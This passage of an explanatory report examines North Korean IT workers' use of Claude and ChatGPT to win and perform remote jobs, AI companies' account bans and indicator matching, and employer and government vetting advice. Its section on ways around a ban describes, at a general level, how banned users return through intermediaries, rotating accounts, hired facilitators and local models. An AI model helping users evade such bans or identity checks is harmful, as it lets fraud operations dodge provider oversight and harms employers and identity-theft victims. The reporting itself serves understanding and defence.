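The best evidence would come from a single source, such as a team's payroll or the performance dashboards some teams keep, that counts workers and their jobs before and after late 2022. Investigators would also need to know how many newcomers to technical work had studied computing, and how long each took to get a first paid job. If people with a few weeks' preparation now do programming that once went only to graduates, and the total number of jobs has risen, Anthropic is probably right. The length of each job matters too, because a worker who is fired after six weeks may earn less than the identity and the laptop host cost.

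Anthropic could test the claim about skill with data it already has. Its researchers have a five-level rating of users' expertise, which they could apply to the banned accounts and to ordinary developers doing similar frontend work. The bans also provide a rougher test, because workers who depended entirely on Claude should have struggled at work as soon as they lost it, unless they switched to another chatbot, which most could have done in a few minutes.

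## How Anthropic, employers and governments responded

In the announcement, Anthropic says it banned the accounts it linked to the scheme as soon as it discovered them and shared its findings with the authorities. It also improved its tools for collecting indicators and matching them with activity on its platform.

Anthropic did more in other cases from the same report. After finding a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, it began building an automated screening tool, called a classifier, for that kind of activity. After finding a ransomware seller, it added ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware. Anthropic lists no new tool for examining users' requests in response to the IT workers.

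Most of the workers' requests looked like anyone else's, and a filter for elementary programming questions would mostly catch beginners. Anthropic later had the same problem with a procurement manager in Moscow, who used Claude to find goods that were probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each price enquiry and supplier search seemed ordinary on its own.

Indicators avoid this problem because they identify the user rather than the request, but they go out of date. The FBI finds that IT workers change bank accounts, street addresses and social media accounts unusually often because bans keep forcing them to start again.

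### The Contagious Interview accounts

Indicators worked much better against the North Korean hackers who opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Their campaign, known as Contagious Interview, uses fake job offers with coding tests that contain malware. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts immediately, before anyone typed a prompt, and the hackers abandoned the other two without using them.

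This case was easier because the hackers signed up using IP addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had reported as North Korean, so Anthropic didn't need to read a conversation or judge anyone's intentions. The IT workers presumably used connections that were harder to link to North Korea, or signed up before anyone had reported theirs.

The bans kept the hackers off Claude but did not stop their campaign. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, the campaign had produced new malware and compromised more than 140 victims by August 2025. Nobody knows how much Claude would have helped them. Anthropic suggests that the hackers may have wanted help with malware and fake coding tests, but they never asked Claude for anything.

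### Ways around a ban

A banned operative can switch to another company's model or return to Claude under another name. A month before Anthropic published its findings, the FBI (2025) reported that people in the United States were helping North Korean IT workers buy web services, including AI models. If one of these helpers opens the account with an American bank card and a home internet connection, Anthropic may have no known indicator to match it against.

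Other banned users have regained access on a large scale. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers and other malicious users who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and reach models through intermediaries that hide their identities. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one person in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. It also banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. North Korean IT workers were not involved in either case but could use the same methods.

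Anthropic can now make users verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. The check could stop a worker who has only a VPN and a new email address, but it is less likely to stop a team that already pays Americans to pass employers' identity checks, since the same people could pass Anthropic's.

A ban also can't stop someone from using a model that runs on their own computers. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. An IT worker who moved to a local model would probably get weaker help with programming, but no AI company would see the requests.

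### What other AI companies found

OpenAI found these workers before Anthropic did. Its *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes dozens of banned accounts whose users wrote CVs with ChatGPT and invented people to vouch for the applicants. The users also appear to have used ChatGPT to answer interview questions and, once hired, to write code, fix problems and message colleagues. They asked it for excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or logging in from the wrong country.

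OpenAI published a second report titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) in June. By then some operatives were trying to generate CVs automatically from job descriptions and persona profiles. OpenAI distinguished a core group from probable contractors, who filled in applications and asked the core group about pay. The operatives used ChatGPT for coding assignments and real-time interview questions, and asked for help making a company laptop appear to be in the right country. They also wanted programs that would move the mouse or keep a computer awake.

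These findings weaken Anthropic's claim in its announcement that it had found "a fundamentally new phase" of the scheme. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described workers using a chatbot both to get jobs and to do them. Anthropic added the claim that the workers couldn't do the jobs without a chatbot, a conclusion OpenAI did not draw. OpenAI was also more cautious about who the users were, writing that their behaviour matched public accounts of North Korean IT workers but that it could not determine their location or nationality.

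OpenAI also points out that the operatives' reliance on AI exposed them. Because they used ChatGPT throughout their work, OpenAI could see each stage and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities. An employer sees only its own applicant, so sharing this information may be the most useful thing AI companies can do, more useful than the bans.

Microsoft suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers had created. One worker can run a dozen personas, so the accounts may belong to fewer than 3,000 people. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025), named after the company's term for this group of workers, reports that they have used AI since 2024 to expand their operations and make them more sophisticated. According to The Record's *Microsoft shuts down 3,000 email accounts created by North Korean IT workers*, the workers used AI to put new photographs into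 stolen documents and make their own portraits look more professional. They also used voice-changing software. Anthropic describes none of this in its case study, so Claude was probably only one of several AI tools in the scheme.

Microsoft wrote about the subject again in March 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *North Korean Threat Groups Using AI in Remote Technical Employee Schemes* (2026) quotes Microsoft's description of "large-scale misuse of legitimate access" at low cost. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) has a section on North Korean government-backed users of its Gemini model. Google has also traced some of the workers' facilitators to Europe.

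Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but has no case about North Korean IT workers. Its one fraud case is about a Chinese studio that ran dating apps with AI personas. The North Korean workers may still be using Claude, and the report may omit them because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and had already written about this scheme. Without a follow-up, there is no public evidence of whether the improved indicator tools caught more of them.

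### Press coverage

Geoff White, who co-presents a podcast on North Korean hacking, broadly accepted Anthropic's account in the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*. He said North Korean workers are often cut off from the outside world, "culturally and technically", and that AI can help them overcome those barriers and get jobs. His explanation differs slightly from Anthropic's. If isolation is the main obstacle, AI helps both people who can't program and well-trained programmers who don't understand a message about a picnic.

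White also said AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves", though his examples were about ransomware. The BBC quoted two other specialists, who discussed hacking and data protection rather than the IT workers. None of the three offered independent evidence on whether the workers could code.

The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, combines the North Korean case with the extortion and ransomware cases in a single entry. One of the entry's three reports is Anthropic's announcement, and the other two open with the extortion case. An automatic classifier filed the entry under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so anyone using the database to count employment fraud could easily miss it.

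### Advice to employers

Governments have responded mainly by telling companies to check identities more carefully. In July 2025 the FBI advised employers to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the companies and universities, and to send laptops only to the address on the employee's identity documents. It also suggested keeping pictures from the interview, in case a different person turned up for work, and asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make an AI-generated video malfunction. The hand test would not detect an applicant who appears on camera as themselves but reads a chatbot's answers.

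A group of governments gave similar advice on 31 July 2026 in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). They warned that the workers were using AI to hide their identities and expand their activities. They recommended that job platforms use stricter document checks, in-person interviews and systems for spotting suspicious accounts. Warning signs include several accounts created with the same identity document and accounts that stay logged in for unusually long periods.

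AI has made one of the governments' warning signs less useful. They advise employers to look for profiles with unnatural phrases that suggest machine translation, but add that large language models can now produce convincing text in a second language. Eleven months after Anthropic described operatives who couldn't write basic code, the governments were still warning employers that the workers "often possess high-level skills" in IT. Both kinds of worker may exist, and a coding test wouldn't easily catch either.

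Some of the advice on verifying identity is also out of date. In 2025 the FBI recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting where possible, but North Korean workers now pay Americans to do both in their place.

The FBI now recommends "identity in depth", which means checking identity in several ways throughout employment instead of relying on one test at the start. Warning signs include frequent changes of bank account, programs unrelated to the person's job, remote desktop software, and a device that lets someone control a laptop from elsewhere. Each can have an innocent explanation, but together they justify a closer look. Since different departments notice different signs, the FBI wants IT, human resources, security staff and managers to compare what they know.

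None of the FBI's October tips for companies is about whether an employee uses AI. That is sensible, because many honest developers use it too. Companies could also use the tips to catch a worker who pays a freelancer instead of using a chatbot.

Checking for several warning signs is better than relying on one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 applicants are North Korean IT workers, and each of three signs appears in 80 per cent of those workers and 5 per cent of honest applicants. If the company investigates everyone with a given sign, it finds 8 workers but also investigates about 500 honest people. If it investigates only applicants with all three, and the signs occur independently, it investigates about one honest person and finds about 5 workers, missing the other half.

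The warning signs are correlated, since an honest contractor who uses remote desktop software may well have unusual hardware too. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives, which could harm legitimate employees and exclude qualified applicants. It particularly cautions against relying on lists of names that North Korean IT workers have used. Many of those names belong to victims of identity theft, who could lose job offers because a North Korean applied in their name.
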